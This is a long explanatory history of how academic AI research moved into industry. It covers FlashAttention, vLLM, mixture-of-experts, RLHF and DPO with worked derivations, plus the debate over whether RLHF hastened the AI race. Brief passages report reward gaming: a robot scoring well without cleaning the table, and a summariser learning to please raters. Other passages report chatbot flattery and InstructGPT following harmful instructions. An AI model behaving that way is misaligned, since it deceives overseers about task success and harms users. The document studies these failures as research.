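The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers tried many ways to approximate it, for example by computing only some of the scores. In *FlashAttention*, a Stanford project, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued that many of these methods reduced arithmetic without saving time, because the delay came from moving data.

An AI chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. On NVIDIA's A100, the slow memory holds 40 or 80 GB and transfers up to 2 terabytes a second. The fast memory transfers about 19 terabytes a second, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 KB of it. Standard attention writes the whole n × n table of scores to slow memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values.

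FlashAttention cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for fast memory. It computes the scores for one pair of blocks, adds their contribution to the output and moves on, so it never stores the full table. Softmax makes this difficult because every weight depends on a total over the whole row, and that total isn't available until the last block. FlashAttention therefore keeps two running numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum of the exponentials measured relative to it, ℓ. If a new block has a largest score m′ and a sum ℓ′, the updated numbers are

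$$m_{\text{new}}=\max(m,m'),\qquad \ell_{\text{new}}=e^{m-m_{\text{new}}}\,\ell+e^{m'-m_{\text{new}}}\,\ell'$$

FlashAttention rescales the output so far by the same factors. After the last block, the output matches standard attention's, apart from tiny rounding differences. Training uses the attention weights a second time, and FlashAttention recomputes them from the blocks because that is faster than fetching them from slow memory.

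Dao and colleagues measured the difference on one configuration of OpenAI's medium-sized GPT-2, with texts of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Slow-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did more arithmetic than standard attention but finished almost six times as fast. Attention is only part of a model, so the gain for whole training runs was smaller. Training the small GPT-2 on eight chips took 2.7 days, against 4.7 days with Megatron-LM, a program built for speed, and 9.5 days with the popular Hugging Face library. FlashAttention also used up to 20 times less memory than other exact methods, because its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text. This let the team quadruple the length of text GPT-2 handled and still train it faster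 than Megatron-LM trained the original. FlashAttention greatly reduced the time and memory needed for long texts, but the arithmetic still grows with the square of the length, as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes.

Developers of large models adopted FlashAttention within about two years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 published innovations used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024, including the Transformer and FlashAttention. Barnett also estimated that Stanford's FlashAttention experiments used more than 15 times as much computing as Google's Transformer experiments had five years earlier. That was still a tiny amount compared with the computing used to train a frontier model.

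### PagedAttention and vLLM

Once a model is in use, it also needs memory for each conversation. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The software stores these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

Nine researchers, seven of them at Berkeley, calculated how much memory the keys and values take up in a model with 13 billion parameters in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li et al., 2023). The model has 40 layers, and in each layer a token needs one key and one value of 5,120 numbers each. At 16-bit precision, a number takes two bytes, so one token needs 2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 bytes, or about 0.8 MB.

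The model could handle up to 2,048 tokens per request. Because systems couldn't predict how long an answer would be, existing ones reserved enough cache memory for the maximum, about 1.6 GB. A request whose question and answer totaled 200 tokens used about 160 MB, or 10% of its reservation. On a 40 GB chip, the model's parameters took up 26 GB and left about 12 GB for the cache, enough for seven full reservations or, with no wasted space, more than 70 requests of 200 tokens. In the Berkeley team's tests, existing systems used only 20.4% to 38.2% of their cache memory for actual tokens.

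The team borrowed its solution from operating systems, which have long divided memory into small fixed-size pages and allocated them as programs need them. PagedAttention stores the KV cache in blocks, which hold 16 tokens by default. A request's blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records where each one is. A request gets a new block only when its last one is full, so it never wastes more than one block. Requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, can share the blocks for that text.

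The team built this into a free program called vLLM, which served two to four times as many requests as the best existing systems with similar delays. The attention step became 20% to 26% slower because the program had to look up where each block was, but fitting more requests on the chip outweighed this slowdown. The gain shrank when memory was plentiful and the texts were short. Orca, one of the two main competitors, was not publicly available, so the team wrote its own version. This could have made the comparison unfair, but on realistic conversations vLLM still handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests as a version of Orca that was given the length of every answer in advance.

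Paging soon appeared in other software, including FlashAttention-2, the successor to the Stanford program, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024). The same paper, *vAttention*, reported that paging made prompt processing up to 37% slower in FlashAttention-2 and proposed a way to allocate memory on demand without it.

### What companies put in and got back

Both inventions drew on company work from the start. FlashAttention's first version grew out of NVIDIA code, and the Stanford team thanked the engineer who had explained it to them. The Berkeley team adapted another NVIDIA program. For its tests, it based the lengths of simulated requests on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and on text generated by an OpenAI model. Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel helped fund both projects, and several US government agencies also funded FlashAttention.

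Company engineers now help maintain software the universities made. SemiAnalysis' *vLLM* describes work with maintainers from Red Hat, NVIDIA, AMD and Inferact. The group replayed realistic, long-running AI agent sessions with very long histories and fixed the problems this exposed. One change let vLLM move part of the KV cache of certain newer models to a computer's ordinary memory. For DeepSeek-V4, this raised output by 81.7% compared with recomputing whatever no longer fitted on the chip. The fixes went into the public version of vLLM, so a university running an open-weight model with it gets them for free.

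Researchers have also studied problems that arose from the software itself. Prabhu and colleagues, one of whom contributed as an intern at Microsoft Research India, studied a bottleneck that PagedAttention had introduced. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) investigates how training can break down when FlashAttention runs with less precise numbers, which developers use to save time and memory.

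All of this is capability research because it makes models cheaper to train and run. It helps safety researchers who run their own models, but it also helps companies deploy more powerful systems sooner.

### Mixture-of-experts, an idea that waited

Some ideas, such as mixture-of-experts models, take much longer to reach deployment. In these models, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a gating network picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Because the other experts don't run, a model can have far more parameters without needing much more computation per token.

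The idea of dividing a network into "experts" dates from a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. Researchers kept working on it, but they had not shown large gains from running only part of a network. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues blamed practical obstacles. Chips were better at arithmetic than at choosing between branches, each expert received too few examples at a time to run efficiently, and the datasets were too small to train so many parameters. Their gating network, which chose the experts for each input, also tended to pick the same few, which then improved fastest and were chosen even more often. They added a penalty for uneven use to counter this.

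"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017) described a mixture-of-experts language model with 4,096 experts that had 24% lower perplexity than models that did about the same amount of computing per word. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the mixture of experts in 1991, was on the Google team that revived it. Noam Shazeer, another member of the team, was also an author of the Transformer paper that year.

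The design has since spread to open-weight models. DeepSeek published its own version, DeepSeekMoE, in 2024, and AMD's Instella-MoE followed in 2026. The idea came from a university, but showing that it worked, decades later, took a large company's chips, data and engineering.

### The ideas that left no trail

This history includes only ideas that succeeded, because people write histories by tracing back from what is in use. Abandoned ideas are much harder to trace, since companies rarely announce that they tried a method and dropped it. The history therefore shows that academic work sometimes reaches products, but not how often.

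The FlashAttention paper includes a few of the missing cases. It compares FlashAttention with six approximate methods, including Linformer, Performer and Reformer, which ran a standard set of long-text tests 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as an ordinary Transformer. Dao and colleagues observed that many such methods had not been widely adopted. A history that began with Linformer would make the route from paper to product look much less reliable. Barnett's list has a similar gap, since it covers only innovations used in two open-weight models and leaves out failed experiments and anything that closed developers kept to themselves.

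We also can't tell from this history what would have happened without the universities. NVIDIA already had fast attention code, and Markus Rabe and Charles Staats had published a memory-saving attention algorithm in 2021. Someone else might have written something like FlashAttention a year or two later. A fairer test would be to take every paper on more efficient attention from a single year, before anyone knew which would succeed, and check what became of each.

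FlashAttention and PagedAttention also had the unusual advantage of making a model faster without changing what it computes. A company can confirm the benefit with a short trial and doesn't have to worry that the finished model will be worse. With a new network design or training method, someone may have to pay for a large training run to find out whether it works. Pachocki's argument that progress depends on computing power is much stronger for such ideas. Mixture-of-experts is the only such idea discussed here that began at a university and had to wait for a company to test it at scale.

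## How training on human feedback went from safety research to ChatGPT and back

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made language models much better at doing what people ask, whereas the inventions in the Transformer's history made them more powerful or cheaper to run. RLHF grew out of university work on teaching game-playing programs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up, partly because they worried about AI safety, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Academics then developed a simpler method with the same goal, which companies also adopted.

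### From Tetris to summaries

Reinforcement learning works only if someone can define the reward, which is easy in a game with a score but hard for a task like giving a helpful answer. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) of the University of Texas at Austin had a person supply the reward by watching a program and scoring what it did. The program learned to predict these scores and chose the actions with the highest predicted scores. In Tetris, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average by its third game, and it learned about ten times as fast as the best programs that taught themselves.

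Harder tasks can take thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can score all of that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a project by OpenAI and DeepMind, presented a method that needed people's opinions on less than 1% of what the program did. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the program practised using those predictions as its reward. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. The basic approach came from papers that Riad Akrour and colleagues had published in 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour.

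Christiano and colleagues had a safety reason for doing this. If a programmer writes a simple formula to score a robot on cleaning a table, the robot may find a way to score well without cleaning it. They tied this difficulty to wider concerns that AI systems might pursue goals people don't share, and thought that being able to communicate what people actually wanted would be a significant step toward addressing them.

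The next step was to try the method on language, but the models weren't good enough yet. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that a prototype built on a recurrent network in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Two years later OpenAI had GPT-2, a Transformer, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used 5,000 human judgements to train it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

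The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 judgements, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters liked this, possibly because copying is an easy way to be accurate and some raters checked for copying as a shortcut. When choosing the best of four summaries, the raters agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while random guessing would have produced 25% agreement. The model had learned to please the raters, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. This is still the method's basic weakness, and it helps explain why chatbots flatter their users.

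In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained the raters more carefully and stayed in close contact with them, which raised agreement to 77% on a choice between two summaries. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but most of it remained after adjusting for length. The researchers also released 64,832 of the comparisons, which gave academics data that would have been expensive for them to collect.

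### How the method works

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. It then has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those preferences.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used one called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

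The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which works much like chess ratings: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Let *x* be the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the answer a person preferred, *y<sub>l</sub>* the one they rejected, and *r* the score. The probability of that preference is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

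where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, −log P, averaged over all the comparisons. The loss is large when the reward model confidently predicts the wrong choice.

The Bradley-Terry model puts every answer on a single scale. If half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the reward model can only learn to score both kinds equally, even though both groups have a preference.

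The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it saw in training. Left alone, the language model would drift towards strange text that happens to score well. So the third step subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, an idea that Ziegler and colleagues took from Natasha Jaques and colleagues. If π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, often called the reference model, the reward becomes

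$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Suppose an answer scores 1.5, training has made it ten times as likely as it was, and β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, so the final reward is about 1.27.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, could do many tasks but often ignored instructions, because it had learned only to continue text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors rated the model's answers, ranking four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts.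 Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The final reinforcement learning used 31,000 more prompts and no new human ratings.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the quirks of its trainers. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

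The small model was better than the large one at giving OpenAI's raters what they wanted on prompts from OpenAI's customers, but it didn't know more. The safety gains were uneven. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about the same amount with no such instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

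Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second.) A well-funded university might have managed that, but it would also have needed GPT-3's weights and a supply of realistic prompts. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from people trying an earlier version of InstructGPT in the company's online playground. About 57% of the customer prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, which public research datasets emphasised because computers can score them easily. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on each of two large public collections of such datasets instead, raters preferred InstructGPT to either version nearly four times out of five.

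This is some of the best evidence for OpenAI's view that developers can learn things from deployment that they can't learn in the laboratory. OpenAI got a better picture of what people wanted from a language model from its customers than researchers got from public datasets. That picture was still narrow, because for most of the project OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues made the same argument for safety research, but conceded that work on current systems does not directly address problems that would appear only in superhuman ones.

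OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, about eight months after the InstructGPT paper and five years after the backflip. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### LLaMA, Alpaca and a cheaper route

ChatGPT's weights were not public, so academics could use it but not retrain it. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of LLaMA, a family of base models, with researchers. Within weeks a Stanford group had produced Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Alpaca used no human comparisons of its own, but it gained some of the benefit of human feedback by imitating a model that OpenAI had trained on it.

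Alpaca and its successors behaved enough like ChatGPT that many people concluded imitation was enough. Lambert, who built open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks this was a mistake and that the companies that took RLHF seriously early came out ahead. But open groups could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that a serious set of human preferences cost. RLHF was also awkward to run because it involved training several models and repeatedly generating text during training, and it was often unstable.

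Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, came from Stanford. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, and the derivation starts from the penalised reward above. For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises the average of that reward over the model's own answers:

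$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This problem has an exact solution. Take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e<sup>r/β</sup>, and divide by whatever number Z(x) makes the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why this is the best possible model, solve the equation for r and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

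$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

Unfortunately nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. DPO gets around this by writing the reward in terms of the best model:

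$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference that contains no reward model and no impossible sum. DPO then puts the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in the place of π*. Let *h*(*y*) be the log-ratio of an answer, which is the logarithm of how many times as likely the model now is to write it as it was at the start:

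$$h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability gives DPO's loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)$$

Suppose that partway through training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, which means the model is about 7.4 times as likely to write it as it was at the start. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1, so it is about 0.37 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the calculation is:

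- The difference between the log-ratios is 2 − (−1) = 3, and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.
- The preference probability is σ(0.3), or about 0.57.
- The loss is −log 0.57, or about 0.55.

Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The model has changed a lot, but the loss has fallen only slightly because β is small. To reach a probability of 0.9, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 22. Training weights each pair by how wrong the model still is about it, so this pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.43 and would be 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model produce incoherent text.

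In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. The summarisation test used the human comparisons that OpenAI had released in 2020, so the company's data helped a university improve on the company's method.

### What companies and open developers did with DPO

DPO's mathematics was public in May 2023, but for several months nobody used it to train an important model. According to Lambert, success depended on finding a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step of training. That autumn two open models, Hugging Face's Zephyr-Beta and the Allen Institute's Tülu 2, showed that DPO worked. Lambert helped build both and so isn't a neutral source. But Meta also used DPO in training Llama 3, its leading open-weight model of 2024, about a year after the paper. The Allen Institute used it for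 Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3.

That is fast for an idea that changes a model's behaviour, and it is a counterexample to the claim that only large companies can test such ideas. Post-training is much cheaper than pre-training, and LLaMA and its successors gave outsiders models to work with. A company could try DPO on an existing model without paying for a new pre-training run. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as more stable than RLHF and much less complex to implement.

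DPO has several known weaknesses. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though in the first case the preferred answer has become less likely. In practice, both answers often become less likely, with the rejected one falling further, and the lost probability may go to answers that nobody rated. DPO also treats a slight preference the same as a strong one. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, while PPO uses scores for answers the model writes during training.

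Researchers have proposed many variants to fix these problems. Lambert considers the choice among them far less important than the data and the starting model, and reports that reinforcement learning still performs slightly better in careful comparisons. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert estimates that DPO achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance. Many developers have accepted the lower performance because DPO is much easier to run.

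Most popular datasets for DPO now use a strong model instead of people to judge answers from other models. For Olmo 3, the preferred answers came from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion parameters. This method assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better, and it is cheap and apparently works well enough. But models used as judges tend to favour long answers and text that resembles their own. A university that trains on such data can end up with a model shaped by a company's choices about what a good answer looks like, without knowing what those choices were.

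By 2026, preference training was one part of a much longer process. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025, used about 5% of its computing for post-training. The share has grown since, mostly because developers now do so much reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. Several recent open-weight models, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek V4, start by training separate specialists, for example in mathematics or coding. The final model then writes its own answers and learns from how the specialists would have continued them. Lambert notes that recipes vary widely and that the developers of the most complex models have not published full details. Outsiders can therefore trace the use of DPO in open-weight models but can't tell how much it is used to train ChatGPT or Claude.

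### Did safety researchers hasten the race?

Anthropic has cited training on human feedback as safety research that was worthwhile even though it made money. Some people who worry about AI argue that its commercial success was harmful, because safety researchers removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the world now has less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

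Christiano answered this in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at that point, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it as it became more valuable. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days. In return, safety researchers got an early start on harder problems. Several proposals for supervising systems more capable than people rely on the same methods, especially learning a reward from scarce and expensive human judgements. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. He also thought it would be hard to persuade anyone to work on RLHF's subtler failures before anyone had built it.

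A critic commenting under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added something like $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that the chat format, easy access and the public's ignorance of recent progress mattered much more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

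Neither side in this exchange used the InstructGPT experiments, in which raters preferred the full 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 73% of the time over a version that had only imitated good answers. That large gap counts against "nearly as well". Ouyang and colleagues, who included Christiano, concluded that for OpenAI's customers, spending more on this kind of alignment was a better investment than training larger models. But raters' preferences don't measure sales, and OpenAI might have narrowed the gap by paying for more and better examples to imitate.

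The commenters relied on less controlled comparisons. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, and Christiano judged the difference between them modest. But the models may also have differed in other ways, including their data. The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, supposedly because Microsoft had not used RLHF. That was a guess about a closed product, and others in the discussion thought Microsoft might just have trained it badly.

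Christiano has the better case that somebody else would have developed RLHF. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues, a group of university researchers, independently trained a summarisation system on a reward learned from human ratings, which Ziegler and colleagues described as concurrent work. The idea of using human feedback on language was therefore not confined to OpenAI's safety team. OpenAI added scale, and as a company selling access to GPT-3, it had a strong reason to make the model follow instructions. The critic objected that the only other laboratory with its own version was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. That overlooks DeepMind, which published two systems trained this way in 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on language and human feedback, had moved to DeepMind by then. Because the few people who knew the method had taken it to other laboratories,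 no large laboratory clearly shows what would have happened without them.

Some critics tried to turn the replaceability argument against Christiano. They said that if others would have done the work anyway, it achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. That's right, but if the safety team brought RLHF forward by a year, both safety researchers and the people building products gained a year with it. To call the work good on balance, Christiano has to believe that the extra time helped safety more than it hurt by speeding up the race. The critics have to believe the opposite, and also that without the safety team, RLHF would have arrived late enough to make a difference.

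The two sides came closer once they put numbers on the effect. The critic was counting AI investment broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so an extra $10 billion was only 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks. The critic thought 8 to 16 weeks. These are guesses about the whole product, and RLHF's share would be smaller. Nobody can check them, because ChatGPT launched only once, with a better underlying model, a new interface and free access at the same time. Investors were also reacting to GPT-3, image generators and each other, and crediting each cause with most of the boom would account for far more than 100% of it.

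The benefit to safety is just as hard to measure. Christiano conceded that the most persuasive argument against the work's value was that much of the follow-up research had not worked well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected methods like debate to become interesting with models about a hundredth the size of those they turned out to need. Researchers could perhaps have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent those years on something that worked at small scale. Whether that would have been better depends on what they would have discovered instead.

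## Who does what today

In its 2022 InstructGPT paper, OpenAI reported how many contractors it had hired, how many prompts it had used and how much computing the training took. Companies now build nearly all of the leading models and disclose much less about them, while universities still write most of the papers.

### Who builds the models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities jointly built five, universities alone built one, and other organisations built two. OpenAI contributed 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and made it open source for only four. In 2020, the number of models with withheld training code was about the same as the number with open-source training code.

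The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks more than 3,700 models and picks out the notable ones by hand. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), a model must meet at least one of five criteria:

- It improved on the state of the art.
- Other researchers cited it heavily.
- It had more than a million monthly users.
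- It was historically significant.
- It cost more than $1 million to train.

The criteria about users and cost favour companies, since few universities have a million users or can spend a million dollars on one training run. A team counts as joint only if at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry, so a company model with 25% of its authors at universities doesn't qualify.

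The count also includes only models, so FlashAttention and DPO don't add to Stanford's total, although developers have used both in leading models. Epoch AI can't count a model that a company uses internally and never mentions. The figures are good evidence of who builds the leading models, but not of where the ideas in them came from.

Computing power is the most obvious reason for the gap. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Most university groups could not afford even the 1,024 chips that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. Careful work on data can make up some of the difference. A later version of Olmo 3 matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

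### What universities and nonprofits do more of

Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%, according to Stanford HAI. These shares count every paper equally, but universities also lead among the 100 most-cited papers of each year. The number of those papers written by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies' influence probably declined less than this suggests, because joint papers are counted separately and Google had authors on seven of the top 100 in 2024. The 2024 ranking may also change as citations accumulate.

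Much academic work explains or tests models that someone else built, as the studies of BERT did. Academics also design many of the benchmarks that companies use to advertise their models.

Nonprofits and volunteer groups have made most of the fully open models (those with public weights, data and code). *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists those most important for research, including BLOOM, from a large community project; Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI; and the Allen Institute's OLMo series. Pythia is a set of models of different sizes, which lets researchers study how a behaviour changes with scale. Among companies, Hugging Face released the fully open SmolLM2, and NVIDIA publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models.

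Lambert also lists models that researchers use heavily even though only the weights are open. Meta or Alibaba made every one of them.

### How often the two sides write together

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied about 127,000 AI preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or without formal review. They used a language model to sort the papers by the authors' employers. Many papers did not give enough information, including more than a third of those from 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these unknown papers by hand for each year and divided the rest in the same proportions. Their adjusted counts are:

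| Authors' employers | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 8,056 (64%) | 28,541 (64%) |
| Companies only | 1,131 (9%) | 3,911 (9%) |
| Both | 3,332 (27%) | 12,380 (28%) |

There is no clear sign that academia and industry write a larger or smaller share of papers together than they did before ChatGPT. The number of joint papers nearly quadrupled, but so did the number of other papers. Without the adjustment, the joint share fell from 20% to 17%. The adjustment for 2025 is based on a sample of 50 papers, 15 of them joint, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower.

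In 2025, about three-quarters of the papers with a company author also had a university author, but only about 30% of the papers with a university author also had a company author.

Maganur and Kejriwal also wanted to know whether joint papers are rarer than they should be. Larger teams are more likely to include both kinds of author by chance, and the average team grew from 4.4 authors to 5.5. They therefore calculated how many joint papers would appear if authors formed teams at random. If a share *p<sub>A</sub>* of all authors are academics and the rest, *p<sub>I</sub>*, work in industry, the chance that a team of *k* people includes both is

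$$P_{\text{mixed}}(k)=1-p_A^{\,k}-p_I^{\,k}$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all of a paper's authors are academics and that all of them work in industry. If 80% of researchers are academics, a pair has a 32% chance of being mixed, and a team of five has a 67% chance. The Normalized Collaboration Index is the actual share of joint papers divided by the expected share. If 20% of five-author papers were joint, the index would be 0.20 / 0.67, or about 0.3. A value of 1 would mean that people choose co-authors without regard to sector.

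The observed index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after the adjustment for unknown employers. It was already low in 2021 and has no sustained trend, so the data don't support Maganur and Kejriwal's view that the divide is deepening. They suggest that unequal computing power is a likely cause of the divide. Random mixing is also a strange standard, because people mostly write with colleagues who work nearby. Two universities in different cities would probably score well below 1 too.

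### Where the researchers go

Universities train many of the people companies hire. In the United States, about 4,000 people a year earn a PhD in computer science or electrical engineering. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched papers to online professional profiles to follow the careers of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023.

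Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 61% worked in academia three years later, compared with 47% of the class of 2020. Over the same period, the share working at one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%, while the share in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%. The share at the six firms rose at least as sharply among graduates of the top 50 departments as among other graduates.

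People who publish AI papers are more likely to join these firms, but they may have wanted to all along. To test whether publication itself makes a difference, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes public both accepted and rejected papers, along with the referees' scores. Luck plays a large part in whether papers with middling scores are accepted. When NeurIPS, another top conference, had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of those that the first had accepted.

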